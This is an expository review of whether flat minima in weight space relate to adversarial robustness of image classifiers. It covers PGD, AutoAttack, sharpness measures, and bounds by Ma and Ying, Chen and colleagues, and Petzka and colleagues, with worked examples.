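# Flat minima in weight space and robustness to input perturbations

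## Two kinds of perturbation and how each is measured

A neural network classifier computes its answer from an input, such as an image, and a list of weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's outputs match the labels of its training examples. A small change, or perturbation, to either the input or the weights can change the answer. Research on adversarial robustness concerns input perturbations that are too small for a person to notice but still make a correct answer wrong. Research on flat minima concerns whether the loss, the number that training reduces, stays low when the weights change slightly from their trained values. Many researchers have suspected that a network that tolerates small changes to its weights will also tolerate small changes to its inputs.

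Let $w$ be the weights, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The network turns $x$ into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The loss $L(w, x, y)$ is nearly always the cross-entropy, which converts the logits to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The clean loss is the average of $L$ over unmodified examples. A small change $\delta$ to the input gives the loss $L(w, x+\delta, y)$, and a small change $\nu$ to the weights gives $L(w+\nu, x, y)$.

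An attacker can choose a different input perturbation $\delta$ for every input, while a single weight perturbation $\nu$ applies to all inputs. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls the worst $\delta$ a "local" worst case for one example and the worst $\nu$ a "global" one for the whole model.

### Changes to the input

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input $x$ as any valid input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier puts in another class. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. Most experiments on flatness and robustness use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Colour values in an image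 file run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8.

To find such an input, an attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Each PGD step moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed radius. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

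They also built the attack into training. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Each training step approximates the inner maximization by running a few iterations of PGD against the current network on a batch of images. It then takes a step of the outer minimization by updating the weights using the loss on the perturbed batch. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

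Such a figure is only an upper bound on robustness, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits, the network's final outputs, by a positive constant can produce this confidence without changing any predicted class. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

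That full set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy
- the same algorithm applied to a loss that logit rescaling cannot affect
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. All but one were less robust than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, measured robustness fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test. The public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to rank more than 120 models by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically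 Constructed Attack Ensembles* was published in 2022.

These attacks are used to estimate two quantities. Robust loss is the loss on each input after the worst allowed perturbation, averaged over inputs. Robust error is the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify, including those it already gets wrong, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) estimates robust loss with PGD and robust error with AutoAttack. It uses PGD for the loss because PGD keeps raising the loss after an input is misclassified, whereas AutoAttack stops there and gives too low a value. It uses AutoAttack for the error because AutoAttack finds some adversarial examples that PGD misses.

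Robust loss and robust error can also change separately. With ten classes, a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found that when robust loss is above this level, reducing it mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers and hardly improves robust error. Rescaling the logits can change robust loss a great deal without changing robust error at all.

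### Changes to the weights

Flatness first drew attention as an explanation of ordinary generalization, meaning performance on new, unmodified data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum should overfit less because it takes less information to describe. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Even that link is in doubt. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found little correlation in modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) proved that a flat minimum can generalize badly and a sharp one well, even when the loss is convex.

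Sharpness is the amount by which a loss rises when the weights move, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Let $L(w)$ be the loss averaged over a set of examples, and let $B$ be the set of weight perturbations under consideration. Average-case sharpness uses random perturbations from $B$, and worst-case sharpness uses the most harmful one:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu \in B}\left[L(w+\nu)\right] - L(w), \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{\nu \in B} L(w+\nu) - L(w)$$

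For small perturbations, both reduce to properties of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the rise in loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu^\top H \nu$. If $\nu$ is random, with independent components of variance $\rho^2$, the expected rise is $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the trace of $H$, the sum of its eigenvalues. If $\nu$ is the most harmful vector of length $\rho$, the rise is $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$, where the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the curvature in the steepest direction.

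Worst-case and average-case sharpness can disagree. A network with 1,000 weights whose Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of zero has the same trace as a network of the same size whose eigenvalues all equal 0.1, but it is a thousand times sharper in the worst case. Real minima look more like the first network's. Around the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues examined, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness depends mainly on the size of the gradient, whereas the gradient's contribution to average-case sharpness cancels out. The usable radii also differ greatly. Stutz and colleagues let random perturbations reach half the norm of each layer's weights, but kept worst-case ones below a thousandth of it.

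Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes a weight change of fixed length relatively smaller in the first layer and larger in the second. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that such rescaling can make the top Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Researchers therefore usually limit the perturbation $\nu^{(l)}$ of each layer $l$ to the same fraction $\xi$ of the norm of that layer's weights $w^{(l)}$, so that $\|\nu^{(l)}\| \le \xi \|w^{(l)}\|$.

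Stutz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an adversarially trained network whose normalization layers cancel any rescaling of the weights before them. Doubling those weights cut the top eigenvalue from 1990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936. Neither change affected robustness. Worst-case sharpness with layer-relative perturbations stayed between 6.48 and 6.50.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that measures using layer-relative perturbations can still change when single neurons, rather than whole layers, are rescaled. Scaling each weight's perturbation by that weight's own magnitude deals with this. Other researchers instead correct the curvature itself, as in relative sharpness, which weights the curvature in one layer by the scalar products of its weight rows. Logit rescaling is harder to correct for because it changes the function.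 Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its logits pushes both the clean loss and its sharpness toward zero. The network then looks flatter, but every adversarial example that worked before still works. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each input's logits by their standard deviation.

Measuring the sharpness of the robust loss requires rerunning the attack each time the weights change, because the worst input perturbation depends on the weights. Reusing the adversarial examples from the original network underestimates the robust loss at the new weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributes two earlier failures to find any link between flatness and robust generalization to this shortcut. According to *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*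 (2025), Hessian-based measures are generally still computed this way.

### Two claims about flatness

Researchers who write that flat minima help robustness may mean either of two things:

- (a) Flatness of the clean loss makes a network robust to adversarial inputs.
- (b) Flatness of the robust loss shrinks the robust generalization gap, the difference between robustness on training data and on test data.

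Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, describe the idea that flat minima make networks adversarially robust as a longstanding hypothesis. Adversarial training is slow. If the hypothesis held without qualification, a method such as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flat minima using only clean inputs, could provide robustness faster.

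Claim (b) assumes adversarial training and concerns its main weakness, the large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. In a typical case from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, an adversarially trained network had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images after 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The corresponding gap in ordinary training is below ten points. Part of the gap comes from robust overfitting, in which test robustness declines late in training while training robustness is still improving.

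Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the other, partly because the claims concern different functions of the weights. The two functions are related, since the robust loss is never lower than the clean loss, but flatness in one is a poor predictor of flatness in the other. Across the adversarially trained models of Stutz and colleagues, robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case sharpness of the robust loss, but only 0.27 with that of the clean loss. The weaker correlation counts against (a) but does not test it directly, because (a) is most interesting for networks trained without adversarial examples.

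The claims also predict different outcomes. If an attacker can fool a network on every training and test image, the network has a robust generalization gap of zero but no robustness. The 2020 experiments on adversarial weight perturbation included a milder case. Early stopping gave the flattest robust loss and the smallest gap of the adversarial training methods compared, but not the best test robustness, because training ended when robust accuracy was only about 60% even on the training images.

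## Turning an input perturbation into a weight perturbation

The simplest argument for claim (a), that flatness of the clean loss makes a network robust, starts from the first layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights. For any perturbation of one input, some change to the matrix has exactly the same effect on that product. If the network tolerates this weight change on that input, it must also tolerate the perturbation.

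### The identity for a linear layer

Suppose a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. Its output changes by $W\delta$. To get the same change from the original input, we can add to $W$ any matrix $D$ for which $Dx = W\delta$. The smallest such matrix is

$$D = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \|D\| = \frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Since $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$, this gives $W(x+\delta) = (W+D)x$.

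For example, if $W=(1,-1)$ and $x=(3,4)$, the output is $Wx=-1$. Adding $\delta=(0.1,-0.1)$ to the input gives $(3.1, 3.9)$ and changes the output to $-0.8$. Since $W\delta = 0.2$ and $\|x\| = 5$, the corresponding weight perturbation is $D = 0.2 \times (3,4)/25 = (0.024, 0.032)$, which has norm 0.04. The new weights $W+D = (1.024, -0.968)$ give the same output on the original input, $3.072 - 3.872 = -0.8$.

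The norm of $D$ is at most $\|W\|\|\delta\|/\|x\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. In relative terms, the weight change is never larger than the input change. It can still be large compared with the weight changes used to measure sharpness. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of half the maximum, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ can change the image by about 6% of its norm, and the matching weight change can be as large as 6% of $\|W\|$. Stutz and colleagues measured worst-case sharpness using weight changes of at most a thousandth of each layer's norm.

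Walter and colleagues give a version of this argument for a linear model and warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks. The warning matters for weights in later layers, and Walter and colleagues then apply the identity to feature vectors instead of inputs. For first-layer weights, the identity is exact even when the rest of the network is nonlinear, because the later layers receive only the product of those weights and the input. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the comparison informally to explain why SAM might improve robustness.

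The same reasoning gives an inequality between gradients. Write a network with a single output as $f(W_1x, W_2)$, where $W_1$ is the first-layer matrix and $W_2$ stands for all other weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top g.$$

The weight gradient has norm $\|g\|\|x\|$, and the input gradient has norm at most $\|W_1\|\|g\|$. Therefore

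$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

If the output responds weakly to small changes in the first-layer weights, it also responds weakly to small changes in the input, unless $W_1$ is large or $x$ is small.

### Ma and Ying's argument

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, combined this inequality with a theory of which minima training can reach. They assume a single output, the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, and weights that fit all $n$ training examples exactly. At such a minimum the Hessian of the average loss is the average of $\nabla_w f\,\nabla_w f^\top$ over the examples, so its trace is the average squared weight gradient. The inequality above then gives

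$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}\;\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The other half of the argument concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. Ma and Ying extended this idea to random batches of size $B$ and to higher moments of the distance. If the $k$-th moments stay bounded near a minimum, then for every weight $w_j$

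$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j}\right)^{2k} \le\; \frac{2^k B^{k-1}}{\eta^k}.$$

For $k=1$, summing over all $p$ weights gives $\mathrm{tr}(H) \le 2p/\eta$, so a larger learning rate $\eta$ rules out sharper minima. For larger $k$, a smaller batch also tightens the bound.

To get from gradients at the training inputs to robustness around them, Ma and Ying need a further assumption. Within some radius $r$ of the trained weights, the weight gradient on each training example must stay below $C$ times the sum of its value at the minimum and 1. They then use the linear-layer identity to trade a nearby input for a nearby weight matrix. For any $x$ within distance $s$ of a training input $x_i$, where $s \le r\min_i\|x_i\|/\|W_1\|$, their theorem states that

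$$|f(x)-f(x_i)| \le \frac{C\sqrt d\,\|W_1^\top\|_{2k}}{\min_i\|x_i\|_{2k}}\left(\left(\frac{2np}{B}\right)^{\frac1{2k}}\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\eta}}+1\right)s,$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and the subscript $2k$ means that the norms use the exponent $2k$ in place of 2. As a numerical guarantee this is loose. With a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, $\sqrt{2B/\eta}$ is 20, and for a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt d$ is about 55. The theorem is more informative about how smoothness depends on the learning rate and batch size.

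To test the link between the two gradients, they trained a fully connected network on five classes of FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), a convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10, and a 14-layer residual network on ten classes of CIFAR-100. They trained five networks for each setting of learning rate and batch size, then compared the root-mean-square weight and input gradients at the training images once training ended. The two correlated strongly, and large learning rates and small batches made both small. This supports the link between flatness and small input gradients, though the learning rate or batch size might affect each gradient separately. The experiments did not measure accuracy under attack.

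### One weight change for all examples

The identity gives each attacked input its own matrix $D$, whereas sharpness measures how much the average loss rises when the same weight change applies to every example. In the numerical example above, suppose the training set also contains the input $(4,-3)$. The matrix $D=(0.024, 0.032)$ changes the output for this input by $0.096-0.096=0$, so the average loss rises by only half as much as the first example's loss.

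With $n$ examples the discrepancy can be a factor of $n$. Suppose the training loss is zero, and let $S_{\max}$ be the worst-case sharpness of the clean loss over a radius that includes $D$. No example's loss can be negative, so one example's loss is at most the sum of all the losses, which is $n$ times their average:

$$L(w,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i) = L(w+D,\,x_i,\,y_i) \le n\,S_{\max}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a limit of 0.001 on the rise in average loss still allows a loss of 50 on one attacked image. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so this inequality rules out misclassification only if $S_{\max}$ is below about 0.000014.

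Removing the factor requires further assumptions, as shown by a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ trained with squared loss on $n$ perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels $+1$ or $-1$. The Hessian is $\tfrac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, and its largest eigenvalue is $1/n$, so the loss becomes flatter even in its sharpest direction as $n$ grows. The smallest weight vector that fits the data is $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$, which has norm $\sqrt n$. A perturbation of length $1/\sqrt n$ can therefore change the output for a training input from $\pm1$ to 0. With 10,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue is 0.0001, and a perturbation of 1% of the input's length is enough.

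*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) contains a similar construction for a nonlinear network. For any set of distinct inputs of length 1, with labels between $-1$ and 1, it builds a two-layer ReLU network that fits the data using at most one hidden neuron per example. The top Hessian eigenvalue is at most $1+3/n$. The 1 comes from an output bias that all examples share. Each example otherwise has its own weights, and averaging over the $n$ examples divides their curvature by $n$. The labels need not vary smoothly, so two almost identical inputs can have opposite labels. The network's output must then change steeply between them, even though its worst-case sharpness is low.

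Ma and Ying's inequality avoids part of this problem by using the trace, which is the average of the examples' own curvatures and does not shrink in the same way. In the linear example, the trace is 1 for every $n$. The inequality therefore bounds the average input gradient without a factor of $n$. Bounding the gradient at a single example still requires bounding the largest of $n$ terms by their sum, which produces the $n^{1/2k}$ in their robustness theorem.

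A different definition of sharpness removes the factor of $n$. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) discusses *m-sharpness*, which splits the training set into batches of size $m$ and averages the largest loss increase that a weight change can cause on each batch. With $m=n$ this is ordinary worst-case sharpness. With $m=1$ every example gets its own weight change, just as an attacker gives every input its own perturbation. For a fully connected first layer, the identity implies that the robust loss on the training inputs is at most the clean loss plus the 1-sharpness, as long as the weight radius is at least $\|W_1\|/\min_i\|x_i\|$ times the attack radius. This holds for both cross-entropy and the squared loss.

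Training against 1-sharpness takes a lot of computation because each example needs its own perturbed copy of the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) notes that this per-example sharpness is always at least as large as the sharpness under one perturbation shared by the whole batch. It approximates the stronger per-example penalty by weighting the examples in a batch differently when computing one shared perturbation.

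### Other limits of the bound

The inequality depends on the size of $W_1$ as well as on flatness. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 makes $\|W_1\|$ ten times larger and the first-layer gradient ten times smaller, so their product and the bound based on it stay the same. But Ma and Ying's final step replaces the first-layer gradient with the gradient for all weights. The second-layer part of that gradient grows tenfold, so the bound remains true but becomes much weaker.

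Ma and Ying argue that SGD does not find such unbalanced solutions, because training with a small learning rate nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In their FashionMNIST network, $\|W_1\|$ rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000. The factor is therefore less of a concern when comparing nearby points in one training run than when comparing networks of different designs.

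Convolutional layers are a more serious difficulty. Ma and Ying include them among the networks their argument covers, but the proof treats every entry of $W_1$ as a separate weight, whereas a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position in the image. Suppose a layer multiplies two pixels by the same weight $k$, and the next layer subtracts one result from the other, so that $f(x)=kx_1-kx_2$. At $x=(1,1)$ the output is zero for every $k$, so the gradient with respect to $k$ is zero, but the input gradient is $(k,-k)$. If $k=10$, moving the input to $(1.05, 0.95)$ changes the output by 1, and no change to $k$ at the original input can reproduce this. Their inequality therefore does not fully explain the strong correlation Ma and Ying observed in convolutional networks.

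The guarantee also applies only near training inputs. Ma and Ying extend it to generalization by assuming that most test inputs lie within a small distance of a training input. The theorem does not cover attacks on test images farther away than that, however flat the training loss is.

### Turning a weight change into an input change

Turning a weight perturbation into an input perturbation is harder. Changing the weights $W of a linear layer by $D$ changes its output on an input $x$ by $Dx$, and an input perturbation $\delta$ has the same effect only if $W\delta = Dx$. If $W$ has linearly independent rows, which requires at least as many inputs as outputs, this equation always has a solution. The shortest solution has length at most $\|D\|\|x\|/\sigma_{\min}(W)$, where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$. When that value is close to zero, reproducing a tiny weight change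 may take a large input perturbation.

When a layer has more outputs than inputs, no change to its input can reproduce the effect of most weight changes. Let $W=(1,1)^\top$ map one input to two outputs, and let $x=1$. Adding $D=(0.1,-0.1)^\top$ to $W$ gives the outputs 1.1 and 0.9, but changing $x$ always gives two equal outputs. Ma and Ying's FashionMNIST network maps 784 inputs to 500 neurons, so an input change could in principle reproduce the effect of a weight change. The first layer of their CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 inputs to more than 14,000 outputs, so no input change can reproduce most changes to those outputs.

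A small input change might still have the same effect on the network's final output, which is usually short. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, use this idea to argue that training on altered copies of images leads to flatter minima. Let $J_x$ and $J_w$ be the matrices of derivatives of the final outputs with respect to the input and the weights. To first order, an input change $\delta$ and a weight change $\nu$ have the same effect when $J_x\delta = J_w\nu$. If both matrices have full rank and there are far fewer outputs than inputs or weights, each kind of change has a counterpart of the other kind. A weight change of length $\gamma$ corresponds to an input change no longer than

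$$\max_{x}\frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_w)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}\,\gamma,$$

where the maximum runs over the training inputs. The bound for the opposite direction swaps the roles of $J_w$ and $J_x$.

Yoo and Yoon justify the full-rank condition with Sard's theorem, by which the output values where the rank drops have measure zero. But the inputs that produce those values need not be rare. A constant function, for example, has zero derivative everywhere but only one output value. Full rank is therefore an assumption about the trained network. Even where it holds, a network that is confident and nearly constant around an input can have a very small $\sigma_{\min}(J_x)$, which makes the bound almost useless there. The first-order approximation also limits the result to small perturbations.

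Where these assumptions hold, robustness implies flatness more strongly than flatness implies robustness. One shared weight change corresponds to a different input change for each example, and robustness already covers different changes for different examples. Robustness over a large enough radius therefore implies flatness without any factor of $n$, whereas the implication from flatness to robustness includes that factor. Yoo and Yoon avoid it by defining a flat minimum strictly, so that the average loss does not rise at all within some radius. If that average is zero, every individual loss is also zero, but a real network's loss is rarely exactly constant.

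The correspondence is closer for random noise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to either each weight or each layer input, with a standard deviation equal to the magnitude of the value being perturbed. For a single neuron, both choices add noise of variance $\sum_k w_k^2x_k^2$ to the weighted sum. In a randomly initialized network with 2,000 hidden neurons, the two kinds of noise produced similar output distributions. This result is for average-case changes in an untrained network, so it does not cover the worst-case changes an attacker would choose.

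### Extensions to deeper networks

Ma and Ying's bound uses only the first layer and a single output. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended it to networks with several outputs. They measure the largest factor by which a very small input perturbation can grow on its way to the output, averaged over the training examples, and call this *maximum local sensitivity* (MLS). For squared loss at a minimum that fits the data,

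$$\mathrm{MLS} \le \|W_1\|\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)}.$$

The bound uses the average over input norms instead of Ma and Ying's minimum, so one very dark image weakens it less. A second version adds up the sensitivity to changes at the input of every linear layer, and its bound involves all the weight matrices. Chen and colleagues also treat residual networks, in which a skip connection carries the input around a layer. Part of the perturbation then never passes through that layer's weights, so the proof bounds the increase in sensitivity at each layer and adds up the increases. Chen and colleagues keep the squared loss because, as with logit rescaling, high confidence can make a network look flat under cross-entropy.

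Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset. Sharpness correlated positively with MLS in every combination, but in four-layer fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, networks with a larger bound tended to have a smaller MLS. Most of the slack in the bound came from replacing the first-layer gradient with the gradient for all weights. Before that replacement, the bound correlated positively with MLS. The version of MLS that covers every layer correlated positively with its bound in every combination, but it includes sensitivity to changes inside the network, which an attacker who controls only the input cannot make freely.

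In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, however, sharpness computed on test images rose during training and was higher still on the images that the network misclassified. MLS followed the same trend, so a flat training loss had not made the network smooth around new inputs.

Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models. Because weight and input scales differ so much between these models, they scaled each weight perturbation by the size of the weight and multiplied the input sensitivity by the norm of the input. Flatter models then tended to be less sensitive, with clusters of exceptions among the MobileViT and FastViT families. This correlation did not appear without the scaling. Like Ma and Ying, Chen and colleagues measured how fast the outputs change near each input, which does not determine how many inputs the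 network would misclassify under an attack of a fixed size.

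## Relative flatness and robustness in feature space

Ma and Ying applied the linear-layer identity to the first layer, which takes the network's input directly. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), Petzka, Kamp and colleagues applied it to a later layer, which takes features that earlier layers have computed. They wanted to explain why flat minima generalize. The central quantity in their explanation is how much the loss rises when the features change, which is a form of robustness, although their experiments did not involve attacks.

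### One weight change for many feature changes

Let $W$ be the weight matrix of one layer, with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. The part of the network before this layer is the feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector of $m$ features. The part after it is a function $g$, so the network computes $f(x)=g(W\phi(x))$. Most applications use the last layer, where each row of $W$ corresponds to one class and $g$ turns the logits into probabilities.

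Petzka and colleagues perturb the features by multiplying them by $I+A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a small $m \times m$ matrix. Multiplying out gives

$$W(I+A)\phi(x) = (W+WA)\,\phi(x).$$

For example, let $W=(1,-1)$, and let $A$ rotate a vector counterclockwise by 90 degrees and shrink it to a tenth of its length. If we add to each feature vector its image under $A$, $(3,4)$ becomes $(2.6,4.3)$ and the output changes from $-1$ to $-1.7$, while $(4,-3)$ becomes $(4.3,-2.6)$ and the output changes from $7$ to $6.9$. Adding $WA=(-0.1,-0.1)$ to the weights instead gives $(0.9,-1.1)$, which produces the same new outputs on the original vectors.

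The first-layer argument needed a different weight change for each attacked input, which produced its factor of $n$. Here one weight change accounts for the perturbations to all the examples, even though each feature vector moves in its own direction. But the perturbations are no longer independent, because choosing $A$ determines all of them.

### Splitting the generalization gap

The generalization gap is the expected loss $R$ on new data minus the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Petzka and colleagues surround each training feature vector $z_i=\phi(x_i)$ with a cloud of random points $z_i+\xi_i$, and assume that every point $z$ in feature space has a single correct label $y(z)$. Let $\ell(z,y)$ be the loss when the chosen layer receives $z$ and the correct label is $y$. Then

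$$R-\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i,y_i) = \underbrace{R-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(z_i+\xi_i,\,y(z_i+\xi_i)\big)}_{\text{representativeness}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(z_i+\xi_i,\,y(z_i+\xi_i)\big)-\ell(z_i,y_i)\Big]}_{\text{feature robustness}}.$$

The split is exact for any choice of clouds, because it subtracts the average loss over the clouds and adds it back. Representativeness is zero if the clouds together reproduce the distribution of features in new data. Feature robustness is the average rise in loss from the centre of a cloud to its other points, so a small value means a robust model.

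If the clouds shrink to single points, feature robustness becomes zero and representativeness equals the whole gap. The split is informative only if the clouds are wide enough to cover new data but narrow enough that the curvature at their centres predicts the loss inside them.

To connect the clouds with the matrix identity, Petzka and colleagues generate them by multiplying each $z_i$ by random matrices $A=rO$, where $r$ is a number up to $\delta$ and $O$ is a uniformly random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). This surrounds each feature vector with a cloud that is the same in all directions and has a radius of $\delta$ times the vector's length.

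### Relative sharpness

If labels stay constant within each cloud, the matrix identity turns feature robustness into the average rise in training loss when $W$ changes to $W+WA$. Let $w_s$ be row $s$ of $W$, and let $H_{s,s'}$ be the block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. At a minimum, the rise is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_{s,s'=1}^{d}(w_sA)\,H_{s,s'}\,(w_{s'}A)^\top.$$

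Now let $A=\delta O$ and average over $O$. An orthogonal matrix preserves scalar products, and a uniformly random one favours no direction, so the average of $(w_{s'}O)^\top(w_sO)$ is $\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle/m$ times the identity matrix. The average rise is therefore $\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'=1}^{d}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

This sum is the relative sharpness of the layer. Petzka and colleagues call it relative flatness, although a small value means a flat loss. Their Theorem 5 states that at a local minimum of the training loss, with labels that stay constant for all feature perturbations of relative size up to $\delta$, average feature robustness is at most

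$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa + O(\delta^3).$$

For a linear model with one output and squared loss, the second derivatives do not depend on the weights. Relative sharpness is then a constant times $\|W\|^2$, the penalty ridge regression adds to least squares to keep the weights small. In the example above, suppose the labels are $-1$ and 7, so the model fits both examples exactly. With the loss $(f-y)^2$, relative sharpness is $2\times\|W\|^2\times 25=100$. For $\delta=0.1$ and $m=2$, the formula gives an average rise in loss of 0.25. This matches the effect of the rotation, which changed the outputs by $-0.7$ and $-0.1$ and so produced squared errors of 0.49 and 0.01, with an average of 0.25.

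Relative sharpness also solves the layer-rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. Multiplying $W$ by 10 and dividing a neighbouring ReLU layer by 10 makes every scalar product of rows 100 times larger and every Hessian block 100 times smaller, so relative sharpness stays the same. Rescaling single neurons doesn't change it either, unless those neurons produce the input features of $W$. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training set and multiplying the matching column of $W$ by the same number.

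Logit rescaling still changes relative sharpness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an exact formula for the last layer under cross-entropy. If the network assigns probability $p_c$ to class $c$, relative sharpness for one example with features $z$ is

$$\kappa=\|z\|^2\left(\sum_c p_c\|w_c\|^2-\Big\|\sum_c p_cw_c\Big\|^2\right).$$

The bracket is the variance of the rows of $W$, weighted by class probability, and it approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. With two classes whose logits differ by 5, doubling $W$ divides relative sharpness by about 37 without changing any predicted class.

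### Are the premises realistic?

Under cross-entropy, a network that classifies every training example correctly is never exactly at a minimum, because scaling up its last layer always lowers the loss. This matters little for the average in Theorem 5, because the matrices $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely, so the first-order effects of a nonzero gradient cancel.

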